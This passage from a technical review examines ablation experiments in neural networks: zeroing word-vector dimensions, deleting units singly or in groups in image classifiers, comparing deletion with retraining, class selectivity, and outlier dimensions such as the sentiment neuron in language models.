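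Both dimensions correlate with word frequency. A linear fit explains 55% of the variation in dimension 31 (R² = 0.55) and 27% in dimension 26. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on these dimensions because word frequency is useful for many tasks, and that other, redundant dimensions provided enough information once these two were removed.

Their experiments with dropout, which switches off random units during training, fit this account. Dropout at a rate of 0.2 made the importance scores much more even. Dimensions 31 and 26 became less prominent in most tasks but still stood out in frequency prediction.

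Dropout evened out the scores and raised suffix accuracy by 3 points, but it lowered part-of-speech tagging accuracy by 5.5 points and more than doubled the frequency error. Removing the two dimensions also evened out the scores, and accuracy stayed about the same. Part of the evening-out under dropout may be an artefact of the score, since a network that starts with a higher loss gets a lower score for the same absolute increase in loss.

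Dimension 31 may also dominate for a reason that has less to do with the usefulness of frequency. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) reports that word vectors share a large common component, so a dimension's average over all words can be far from zero. Setting such a dimension to zero shifts every word by a similar amount and may push the network's inputs outside the range it saw in training. Some of the measured damage would then be spoofing, in Li and Janson's sense, rather than lost information. Replacing the dimension with its mean would help separate the two, but Li and colleagues only set dimensions to zero.

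*All-but-the-Top* also supports the link to frequency, and extends it from single dimensions to directions. It subtracts the component common to all the word vectors and projects out the few directions along which they vary most, about one for every hundred dimensions. The top two directions significantly encode word frequency. Removing the top directions improved results with both GloVe and word2vec vectors, so the directions along which representations vary most do not always carry information a task needs. Frequency-linked dimensions with unusually large values also occur in transformers.

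Li and colleagues note in a footnote that word2vec vectors have no dimension strongly associated with frequency, presumably because word2vec skips many occurrences of common words during training. This may be true of single dimensions, but frequency information can also be spread over many dimensions, where a score computed one dimension at a time can miss it. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) trained word2vec, GloVe and FastText on the English Wikipedia and compared random pairs of words. In all three, pairs of very common words were more similar on average than pairs from any other combination of frequencies. Still, the word2vec network's error in predicting frequency was 1.059, three times that of the GloVe network, so word2vec vectors probably do contain less frequency information, or contain it in a form that is harder to extract.

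### The claim about higher layers

Li and colleagues also zeroed single hidden units and found that the importance scores were generally lower and more even in higher layers. They concluded that the final decision is more robust to changes in any particular dimension of those layers. This is a fair reading of their heatmaps for single units, but it shouldn't be extended to several units at once, because they never erased more than one at a time.

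A layer that relies heavily on one unit can still withstand the erasure of several units better than a layer that spreads its contributions more evenly. Suppose two layers have 50 units each, and the contributions in each layer add up to a margin of 2.0. In layer A, one unit contributes 1.5 and the other 49 share the remaining 0.5 equally. In layer B, 25 units contribute 0.3 each and the other 25 contribute −0.22 each. Erasing one unit can remove three quarters of layer A's margin, but no more than 15% of layer B's. Erasing the seven largest contributions, however, leaves layer A with a margin of about 0.44 and the same label, while layer B's margin falls to −0.1 and its label flips.

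The range of the reported scores is another reason to reverse the sign in the paper's printed importance formula. The printed formula cannot produce a score above 1, yet many of the reported scores are higher. With the sign reversed, the score is the relative rise in loss, which cannot be lower than −1. The lowest score in the paper is −0.93, for the word "effective" in a lukewarm film review.

### Spare dimensions in newer text embeddings

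The vectors that current language models produce for whole texts seem even more redundant than GloVe's word vectors. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that vectors from two models, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, lost very little classification performance when cut to their first 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the original number. Vectors from another model, E5-large, lost about 13 points when cut to an eighth of their length, and search and similarity tasks were more sensitive to the cuts than classification.

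The removed dimensions need not be the first ones, either. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues found in 2025 that removing a random half of the dimensions did only minor damage to retrieval and classification. Researchers usually test classification by training a new classifier on the shortened vectors. If Takeshita and colleagues did so, their results, like the retrained accuracies of Li and colleagues, show how much information is redundant but not how well a classifier trained on the full vectors would perform after the removal.

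### Arguments for and against retraining

Hooker and colleagues give the standard argument for retraining. A replacement value such as zero or the mean is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. Without retraining, the measured damage combines the loss of information with spoofing, in which the network treats the replacement value as informative. They therefore train five new networks from random starting weights for each condition and compare the results with those from removing the same number of inputs at random. If accuracy falls even after retraining, they argue, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network.

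Later work has questioned this inference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* compares two ways of deleting half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, both of which ignore the classifier. Networks retrained on images with random pixels missing reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Deleting scattered pixels leaves nearly identical neighbours in place, while deleting a rectangle removes most of those neighbours too. The drop in accuracy after retraining therefore depends heavily on where the data contains near-copies. The same probably holds for dimensions. Removing one of two near-identical dimensions should barely lower a retrained network's accuracy, however the original network used them.

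Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute the problem to the fact that a network may not learn to use every relevant feature in the data, and may ignore one completely if another supplies the same information. A retrained network can then use the features the original ignored and reach a high accuracy that has little to do with the original. Like Hooker and colleagues, they work with input features, but they keep the supposedly important features instead of removing them, and retrain only the last layer, the classification head. The other layers stay as they were, so the test remains closer to the network under study. It also takes about a hundredth of the computation when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes.

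Both sides have a point, because they want to know different things. For someone asking whether an existing classifier's predictions survive an erasure, the distortion from an unfamiliar replacement value is part of the answer and shouldn't be removed, even when a replacement value such as zero is what causes the classifier to fail.

### Retraining part of a network

After deleting part of a network, an experimenter can retrain only some of the remaining weights, instead of keeping them all fixed or retraining from scratch. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) deleted single units and pairs in a small network, and also tested partial retraining on VGG-19, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They deleted a quarter of the filters in one of the two layers where deletion did the most harm, then froze the layers nearer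 the input and trained the rest. After one pass through the training pictures, the network was within 1 percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring. The initial damage had varied by up to 30 percentage points between deletions, but this made little difference to the recovery.

The researchers then repeated the cycle of deletion and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone. After retraining, the loss in top-5 accuracy was still less than 4 points. But each pass of retraining covered 1.2 million pictures, and the surviving filters could have changed to take over the work of the deleted ones. The experiment therefore shows that the earlier layers supply enough information and that about a fifth of the filters can carry it after retraining, but not that those filters already carried it before the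 deletions. Top-5 accuracy is also a lenient measure, because it can stay the same when the predicted label changes.

Retraining does not always restore performance. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) disabled a whole pathway in a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, and retrained only the final readout. The network partly recovered on a memory task but stayed close to chance at judging whether a count was odd or even. A mismatch between the readout and the altered representation therefore cannot explain the whole loss. Either the information was gone, or it survived in a form that a simple readout could not use.

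Another counterexample comes from deleting single weights, the connections between units. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, sorted all the weights of several image classifiers by size, deleted one band at a time and retrained the rest. After they deleted the largest 10%, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level. Nearly all of this permanent damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from the loss of the other bands. Deleting a weight does not remove a dimension, so other weights could in principle have carried the same signal. The networks may have failed to recover more because damaged networks are hard to retrain than because information was lost.

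### The same network tested both ways

Hooker and colleagues compared the two procedures on input pixels. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compares them inside a network, but removes whole blocks of layers rather than single dimensions. The network labels each position along a genome by ancestry, and its later blocks let each label depend on a longer stretch of sequence. Tian either deleted these long-range blocks from the trained network or trained a network without them from the start. On simulated genomes, deleting the blocks lowered accuracy by 35 points and training without them lowered it by 4, a ratio of 8.3. On real human genomes, the drops were 29 and 2 points, a ratio of about 16.

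Tian then changed only the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations by their mean and spread, and repeated both tests at one level of difficulty.

| What the normalisation averages over | Accuracy lost, blocks deleted | Accuracy lost, retrained without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| no normalisation | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| each position separately | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| training batches, fixed at test time | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
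| the whole sequence | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| the whole sequence, in groups of channels | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

When normalisation computes the mean and spread over the whole sequence, it gives every position a summary of that sequence, even without the long-range blocks. Ancestry labels come in long runs, so this summary is nearly enough to choose the label. A network trained without the blocks learns to use the summary. A network trained with them cannot switch to it when they are deleted, because its weights were fitted with the blocks in place and the deletion also removes the blocks' normalisation layers.

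The losses from deletion are nearly the same in all five rows, so deletion alone cannot distinguish the networks in which the blocks are replaceable from those in which they are not. It does show that all five trained networks collapse without the blocks, which retraining alone would not reveal. Tian says the deletion figure overstates the blocks' contribution by a factor of 8 to 16. That is right if "contribution" means what the architecture would lack without the blocks, but the deletion figure is the correct measure of how well the trained network withstands their loss.

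Deletion and retraining can even show different trends. In a milder version of the test, Tian removed only the longest-range blocks and measured how much of the network's above-chance accuracy remained as the two ancestral populations became harder to tell apart. The remaining share fell from 79% to 28% after deletion, but only from 97% to 90% after retraining. These figures are rough because each condition had only three training runs, but the gap is wide enough to change the conclusion about whether harder tasks depend more on the long-range blocks.

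## Deleting units in image classifiers, singly and in groups

Between 2018 and 2022, studies that deleted units from trained image classifiers without retraining them seemed to disagree. Some found that single units barely mattered, while others found that deleting one could make the classifier mislabel half the pictures in a class. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how wide the layer was, which units the experimenters deleted first, and whether they measured accuracy on all classes or only one. Unless stated otherwise, deleting a unit here means setting it to zero.

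### Random deletions and memorised labels

Morcos and colleagues deleted units from three networks: one with two hidden layers that classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They plotted accuracy against the number of deleted units and averaged each curve over ten random orders of deletion. They drew the units from all hidden layers of the digit network, but only from the last three layers of the other two. Each curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and falls to chance once every unit is gone. A curve that stays flat up to 30% means the network withstands the loss of a typical 30% of its units, though losing a particular 30% might still sharply reduce its accuracy.

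Morcos and colleagues mainly compared networks that had learned a rule with networks that had memorised answers. They shuffled some or all of the training labels, which a network could then learn only by memorising them. Random labels can't be predicted for new pictures, so they measured accuracy on the training pictures, where every intact network scored close to 100%. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer deletions, although shuffling a larger fraction of the labels did not always make the loss come sooner. Adding random noise to all units at once, which disturbs mixtures of units as well as single ones, gave the same result on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

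Morcos and colleagues attribute this to capacity. Memorised answers take more space to store than a rule, so a memorising network uses more of its directions, and a random deletion is more likely to hit one that matters. The way a final linear layer adds up contributions to the margin suggests another possible reason. Suppose the last hidden layer has 100 units and the margin is 2. If every unit contributes 0.02, deleting any 50 leaves a margin of 1. If 60 units contribute 0.2 each and 40 contribute −0.25 each, deleting a random 50 still leaves 1 on average, but the margin falls below zero in roughly 15% of draws. Networks whose margins are small differences between large opposing contributions would therefore be fragile under random deletion. Memorising networks may be like this, but the deletion curves alone cannot confirm it.

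The link with generalisation also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that did best on new pictures withstood random deletions better than the five that did worst. The researchers caution that the apparent jump in robustness between clusters of networks may reflect the limited variety of solutions that training found. The learning rate might also have influenced both robustness and generalisation, so the comparison does not show that one causes the other.

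The association is strong enough to be useful in practice, at least on simple data. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 different training settings, the area under the deletion curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures. In one network trained on digits, the area began to shrink during training when the loss on new pictures began to diverge from the loss on the training set.

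Morcos and colleagues also compared two replacement values in the CIFAR-10 networks. Fixing feature maps at their means, computed separately for each position in the map, did clearly more damage than fixing them at zero, contrary to the common view that the mean is less disruptive. A likely reason is that these networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, so later layers often received zeros during training. Many maps fixed at their means together form a combination that probably no picture produces. The mean is closer to a single unit's usual values, but replacing many units with their means can still give later layers more misleading input than replacing them with zeros.

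### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout trains a network with random units switched off at each step, but Morcos and colleagues argue that this protects against deletion only up to a limit. A network with enough spare units can withstand dropout by storing a few copies of each memorised item, and training does not favour more copies than the dropout rate requires. If an item has three copies, deleting a random 20% of units has a 0.8% chance of destroying all three, while deleting 70% has a 34% chance.

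To test this, they trained digit networks with 2,048 units per layer at dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Deleting units barely affected performance until the fraction deleted exceeded the dropout rate used in training, whether the labels were true or random. Beyond that point, performance collapsed much sooner in the networks trained on random labels than in those trained on true labels. The dropout rate made little difference among networks trained on true labels, so most of their robustness to larger deletions must come from something else.

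Batch normalization rescales each feature map using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of training images. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to random deletions than networks trained without it. The units in the batch-normalized networks also responded less selectively to single classes, but each carried more information about the classes overall. Information spread over many units should survive random deletions better, which fits this result, but the experiment did not vary the spread of information separately from the normalization.

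Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Batch normalization reduced the harm that deleting one unit could do to any single class. This held in all five convolutional layers, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Dropping half of the feature maps in the fifth layer during training reduced the harm in that layer even more, but lowered accuracy by 2%. Single deletions in the fourth layer then harmed individual classes more than before. Dropout in one layer can therefore shift the dependence on single units to another layer, and testing only the layer with dropout would overstate the network's robustness.

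### Class selectivity as a guide to importance

Researchers often describe a unit by what it responds to, for instance as a "cat unit". To test whether such units matter more, Morcos and colleagues borrowed an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A score of 1 means only one class activates the unit, and 0 means all classes activate it equally.

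The selectivity index poorly predicted a unit's importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss after its deletion was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and later layers had none. Replacing the index with mutual information, which can also be high for units that distinguish several classes, gave similar results.

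The index may cause part of the failure because it divides by the unit's overall activity. A unit that averages 0.02 on one class and 0 on the others gets the maximum score of 1, while a unit that averages 2 on one class and 1 on the others gets only 0.33. Deleting the first unit changes the layer far less than deleting the second. A layer with many quiet, selective units would show a weak or negative correlation between selectivity and importance even if its active selective units were important.

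### One class or all classes

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on the scene photographs of Places, and measured accuracy on each class separately. They also found that deleting any single unit made little difference to overall accuracy, with losses always below 1% in AlexNet's convolutional layers. But deleting the bed unit lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15, and deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

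Deleting a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, as in the earlier study, but reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both losses. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's responses, which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy when that unit was deleted. It was right for about 39% of the units in two networks not used in its training.

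The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look somewhat large even if the erasure does nothing special, so the result needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues obtained one by rotating the representation. A random rotation replaces the units of a layer with an equal number of perpendicular directions, each a mixture of all the units. Reversing the rotation restores the original numbers, so the intact network's predictions stay the same. Setting one rotated coordinate to zero before reversing the rotation erases one random direction. The largest drops in class accuracy were clearly smaller for these directions than for single units. A rotation preserves the total squared length of the representation, so erasing a random direction removes the same squared amount, on average, as erasing a unit. Erasing single units causes larger drops because what they carry is concentrated on a few classes.

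Both papers can therefore be right about large sets of classes, since severe damage to one class barely changes the average accuracy over 365, especially when accuracy on other classes rises slightly. Zhou and colleagues show that the errors are spread unevenly across classes, so the average alone is not good evidence that predictions are robust.

Averaging explains less of the result on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, however. With ten classes of equal size, completely losing one class lowers overall accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, an easily visible drop. If deleting highly selective units in those networks rarely causes such a loss, either other units must compensate for the deletion or the deleted units must have had little influence. Deleting units one at a time cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

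### A layer of 20 units

Meyes and colleagues tested a much narrower network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, which classified 94.6% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They deleted the units of the first layer one at a time. The network has no constant terms, so setting a unit's incoming weights to zero removes it completely.

| Unit deleted | Overall accuracy lost (points) | Effect on particular digits |
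|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose over 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | mainly 1, 6 and 9 lose |
| 19 | 11.6 | almost only 1 loses |
| 6 | 1.4 | little change |

Three other units had effects as small as unit 6's, so the layer contained both indispensable and nearly idle units. The nearly idle units could be identified without deleting anything, because their incoming weights had barely changed from their random starting values. In 20 other networks, units whose weights had changed more during training were generally more important.

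Unit 19 also shows why a highly selective unit can be less important overall than a less selective one. It matters almost exclusively for one digit, but deleting unit 12, which matters for several, lowers the network's accuracy nearly four times as much.

Meyes and colleagues then deleted pairs of units from the same layer. They report that deleting a pair did more damage than the two single deletions added together, and attribute this to redundancy, since either unit can represent a digit well enough without the other. Deleting units 12 and 19 together made the network misread 6s that it still read correctly after either single deletion. These made up more than half of all 6s, if the reported share is taken over the whole class. Deleting unit 12 alone had lowered accuracy on 6s by about 30 percentage points. Even if deleting unit 19 alone made the network misread all of the same images,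 the joint loss would exceed the sum of the single losses by roughly 20 points, provided that images misread after a single deletion were also misread after the joint deletion. Units 4 and 16 had the largest excess of any pair.

Deleting two units together can also raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Deleting unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 percentage points, deleting unit 10 raised it by 0.45, and deleting both raised it by 5.16. The test set has 892 pictures of a 5, so these are net gains of 28, 4 and 46 correctly classified pictures.

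These counts show that one unit can keep a label from changing when another is deleted. They don't show that the two units interact inside the network, since purely additive contributions can flip labels in the same way. The paper describes in detail three of the layer's 190 possible pairs, chosen for their striking effects. Experiments designed to test additivity would be needed to find out how common such excesses are.

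### Width and the difficulty of the task

Deleting a single unit caused a drop of up to 44.5 points in a layer of 20 units, while deleting many of the selective units in the digit networks of Morcos and colleagues, which had 128 units per layer, had almost no effect. Both studies used MNIST, which suggests that width accounts for much of the difference. A wider layer can hold more copies of a unit, and each unit can contribute a smaller share of the margin. The comparison is imperfect because the networks were also trained differently and the studies measured damage differently. Even in a wide layer, some units can contribute much more than others, as the waterfall unit shows.

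In wide networks, deleting groups of units is more informative than deleting single units. Meyes and colleagues, whose retraining results for the convolutional network VGG-19 are described above, also measured the damage before retraining. They deleted groups of filters with similar weights, up to a quarter of a layer at a time. This tests redundancy more severely than deleting random filters, because near-copies are likely to be deleted together. When the groups made up 10% of a layer, two of the 16 convolutional layers were far more sensitive than the others. Increasing the groups from 10% to 25% hardly affected another layer, which suggests that its remaining filters or other layers could supply the same features. Some deletions raised accuracy.

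Robustness depends on the task as well as the network's width. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on pairs of MNIST digits. Some networks learned to tell 0 from 7, which look very different, and others to tell 7 from 9, which look alike. They then removed the smallest weights step by step, without retraining. Networks trained on the harder pair lost accuracy much sooner. This experiment removed weights rather than units, but a smaller typical margin on the harder task would make either kind of damage more likely to flip a label.

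### Which units go first

Deleting units in random order estimates the damage from losing a typical set, but an adversary, or a researcher interested in the most influential dimensions, needs to know the damage from losing a chosen set. Zhou and colleagues compared the two in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For each class, they repeatedly deleted whichever unit reduced that class's accuracy most. Deleting five units this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting random sets of the same size made a negligible difference.

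Classes start at an average accuracy of only 50.6%, so removing a class's five most important units eliminates more than half of the accuracy it can lose, and removing ten eliminates about four fifths. In this 256-unit layer, a random set of ten units contains none of a class's ten most important units about two thirds of the time, and rarely contains more than one or two. The layer can therefore appear highly robust when units are deleted at random, even though it is very fragile when they are chosen for their importance.

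Deleting the second five units added less damage than deleting the first five, but this does not mean that the effects are sub-additive. The curve would flatten even if the units' contributions to the margin added up, because the procedure first deletes the units whose loss does the most damage, and accuracy cannot fall below zero.

The order of deletion can reverse a comparison between networks. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, trained 80 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, varying the training method and the share of random labels. For each class, they ranked the units of a late layer by how strongly each responded to that class's pictures. They then deleted the units in order, once starting with the most active and once starting with the least active.

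In networks that generalised well, deleting a few of the most active units reduced accuracy on the class to chance. Deleting the least active units first often raised accuracy slightly, until only a small group remained and accuracy collapsed. In networks trained with a higher proportion of random labels, accuracy depended on a larger number of units. Reducing it to chance therefore took more deletions when the most active units went first, and it began to fall after fewer deletions when the least active went first.

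Zhao and Zhang combine the two turning points into one number. Let M be the number of units in the layer, n₀ the number of most active units whose deletion reduces the class to chance, and n₀ʳ the number of least active units whose deletion leaves accuracy at its highest. Then

ζ = (n₀ + M − n₀ʳ) / 2M

For example, suppose that in a layer of 512 units, deleting the 30 most active destroys accuracy on a class, and accuracy peaks after deleting the 450 least active, which leaves 62. Then ζ = (30 + 62)/1,024, or about 0.09, so the class depends on a small group of units. ζ and the area between the two curves together predicted the gap between training and test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.979 in the 72 networks used for fitting and a typical error of about 5 points in the eight held out.

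Morcos and colleagues report that networks that generalise well are more robust to random deletions, while Zhao and Zhang report that such networks are less robust to losing their most active units. These findings could both hold if each class depends on a small group of units, because random deletion will usually miss most of the group, while deletion in order of activity removes it first. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the studies used different networks and data.

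### Selective units by depth and stage of training

Deleting selective units in groups also changes some of the results. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) deleted units from each of the four modules of ResNet-50 in turn, starting with the most selective. This did less harm than deleting random units in the first three modules, but more in the last. We would expect this if the final layers need units that favour particular classes to choose a label, while the earlier layers mostly need features that many classes share.

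Ranadive and colleagues repeated the deletions at different stages of training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data and then fell in the early and middle modules. When selectivity was at its peak, deleting selective units in those modules did more damage than later in training, though still less than deleting random ones. Suppressing selectivity from the start of training impaired the final network, but suppressing it from the sixth pass onwards made little difference. They conclude that many selective units in a finished network are left over from an early stage of training when they were useful.

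Deletion shows only what a trained network uses, and not whether it had to learn selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed the second question by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = usual loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only roughly 2% in accuracy. In ResNet18, encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5.

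Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the directions, each mixing several units, with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not merely moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units.

Like removing a dimension and retraining, this intervention produces a different network. It shows that a network can classify well without highly selective units, but an ordinary network that has learned such units may still depend on them. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that deleting single units can miss a property's importance when the network has redundancy. They cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity looked unimportant when units were deleted one at a time but beneficial when they were deleted cumulatively.

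Robustness to erased units is also different from robustness to altered images. In a later summary of this research, Meta AI (2020) reports that networks with less selective units were more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images.

### Grouping units by selectivity and activity

If selective units with low activity weaken the correlation between selectivity and importance, sorting units by activity as well as selectivity should reveal a stronger pattern. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted units this way in four convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each class and layer, they plotted each unit's overall average activity against the difference between its average activity on that class and on other classes. They divided the plot into 16 cells with equal numbers of units and deleted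 the units in one cell at a time.

They measured damage as a deficit, the number of places the correct class fell in the network's ranking after the deletion. A fall from first to fifth was a deficit of four. In all four networks, deleting the cell with the most selective and most active units caused the largest average deficit. Few other cells caused large deficits in AlexNet and VGG16, but several did in the other two networks. The deficit also depended on the class and layer. Deleting the most harmful cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places out of 1,000, but no cell in any layer lowered "junco", a type of bird, by more than 60.

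Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each cell's units to measure how well those units identified the class. Cells of units that were strongly active on other classes and quiet on the target class identified it about as well as cells that favoured it. Yet deleting the cells that were quiet on the target class did not affect the network's ability to recognise it. So even when a separate classifier can identify a class from a group of units, deleting those units may not change the network's label.

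Activity may also matter for a simpler reason. Setting a very active unit to zero changes the layer more than zeroing a quiet one, so some of the damage in the most active cell may be spoofing. Replacing units with their means would remove much of this difference, though the CIFAR-10 result above shows that this can also do harm. Either way, single-unit studies that sorted by selectivity alone would have averaged over active and quiet units, which Hayne and colleagues suggest is why they found only a weak relationship.

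### Deletion in current vision models

Most recent image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them with attention heads and MLPs. In these models too, deleting chosen units lowers accuracy more than deleting random ones. *Granular Concept Circuits (2025)* identifies circuits, sets of connected units that respond to a particular visual concept. Deleting these circuits in transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while deleting the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81. The paper measures accuracy here instead of the drop in class scores because normalisation layers can hide score changes that still affect the decision.

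*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) selects units by their joint contribution to the prediction. Zeroing or doubling the selected units changed accuracy more than doing the same to units chosen by other methods. Selecting units jointly could in principle reveal backup units that ranking by individual effect would miss, but the larger change in accuracy alone does not show that it did.

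*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) estimates the effect of deleting units instead of deleting them. It scores each MLP unit in the last block of a vision transformer by multiplying the slope of the class score with respect to the unit by the distance between the unit's value and its mean, then keeps the 50 highest-scoring units for each class. If the later computation were linear, the estimate would be exact for replacing the unit's value with its mean. It takes little enough compute to apply to every unit, but it can miss a backup that becomes active only after a large change.

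Deleting units can also harm some classes and help others outside vision. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) deleted 26 units that classical music and jazz shared in an audio model. This affected those two classes more clearly than a random deletion did, and accuracy on country and pop improved.

Much smaller deletions can disrupt a network that passes its information through a narrow component. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tested InstructBLIP, a model that writes answers to questions about pictures. Its vision encoder processes the picture, and a smaller module called the Q-Former passes the result to a language model. Deleting 0.33–1.63% of the Q-Former's units made visual perception fail, compared with 8–26% of the vision encoder's. For pictures of dogs, deleting 20,000 of the encoder's 239,616 units lowered a score for how well the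 text matched the picture by 31%, and deleting 70 of the Q-Former's 9,216 units lowered it by 30%.

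## Single dimensions with outsized influence in language models

Deleting one unit from an image classifier often harms only a few classes, but some language models contain single dimensions with much wider influence. The evidence for this influence concerns two properties, sufficiency and necessity. A dimension is sufficient if a classifier can predict the label from it alone, and necessary if the classifier fails without it. A sufficient dimension may be unnecessary because other dimensions hold the same information. A classifier may also fail without a dimension that carries almost no information about the label.

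### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe the best-known unit sufficient to classify sentiment on its own in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with one layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were positive. They then ran labelled reviews through the network and trained a linear classifier on the units' values at the end of each review. One unit was so informative that a simple threshold on it correctly labelled 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

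Radford and colleagues concluded that one of their network's 4,096 units holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains. This does not follow, because the other units could also hold that information. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this possibility in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training new classifiers with and without the unit on four collections of reviews.

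| Units the classifier could use | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| all except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered scores by at most 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron is therefore nearly sufficient on its own, but a newly trained classifier does not need it.

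Whether an existing classifier needs the sentiment neuron is still unknown. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after every deletion, so their result is the same kind as the one for dimensions 31 and 26 of the GloVe word vectors. The classifier trained on all the units gave the sentiment neuron an unusually large weight. Setting the neuron to zero in that classifier, with the other weights fixed, could change many more predicted labels than the table suggests.

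Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while the trained network wrote new reviews. The reviews came out positive or negative to match, although some of the negative ones also contained positive sentences. This shows that the neuron influences the network's predictions of the next byte. But fixing the neuron's value imposes a signal rather than removing one, so the experiment does not show what the network would write if the neuron carried no information.

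### Classifying from one outlier dimension

Transformers have outlier dimensions, whose activations or weights are far larger than those of the other dimensions in the layer. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested whether one such dimension is enough for classification. They fine-tuned (further trained) eight small language models on five tasks with two classes each. In each fine-tuned model, they fitted a threshold to the dimension with the largest variance, much as Radford and colleagues had done.

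In GPT-2, the threshold averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the full model. The gap was larger in BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words (69.4% compared with 83.6%), and in its variant RoBERTa (71.2% compared with 88.2%). A smaller outlier dimension sometimes worked much better than the largest. On a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, replacing the full BERT model with a threshold on its largest outlier dimension reduced accuracy by more than a fifth, while using the fifth largest reduced it by only 0.56%.

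Rudman and colleagues conclude that the value of a single outlier dimension drives the model's decisions. They did not erase any dimensions, so their experiment shows only that this dimension is sufficient for classification in some models. They also found several other dimensions that could classify well alone, which suggests that fine-tuning encodes the label in many dimensions. Erasing the largest outlier dimension from a fine-tuned GPT-2 might therefore hurt its performance only slightly.

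### Erasing outlier dimensions from BERT

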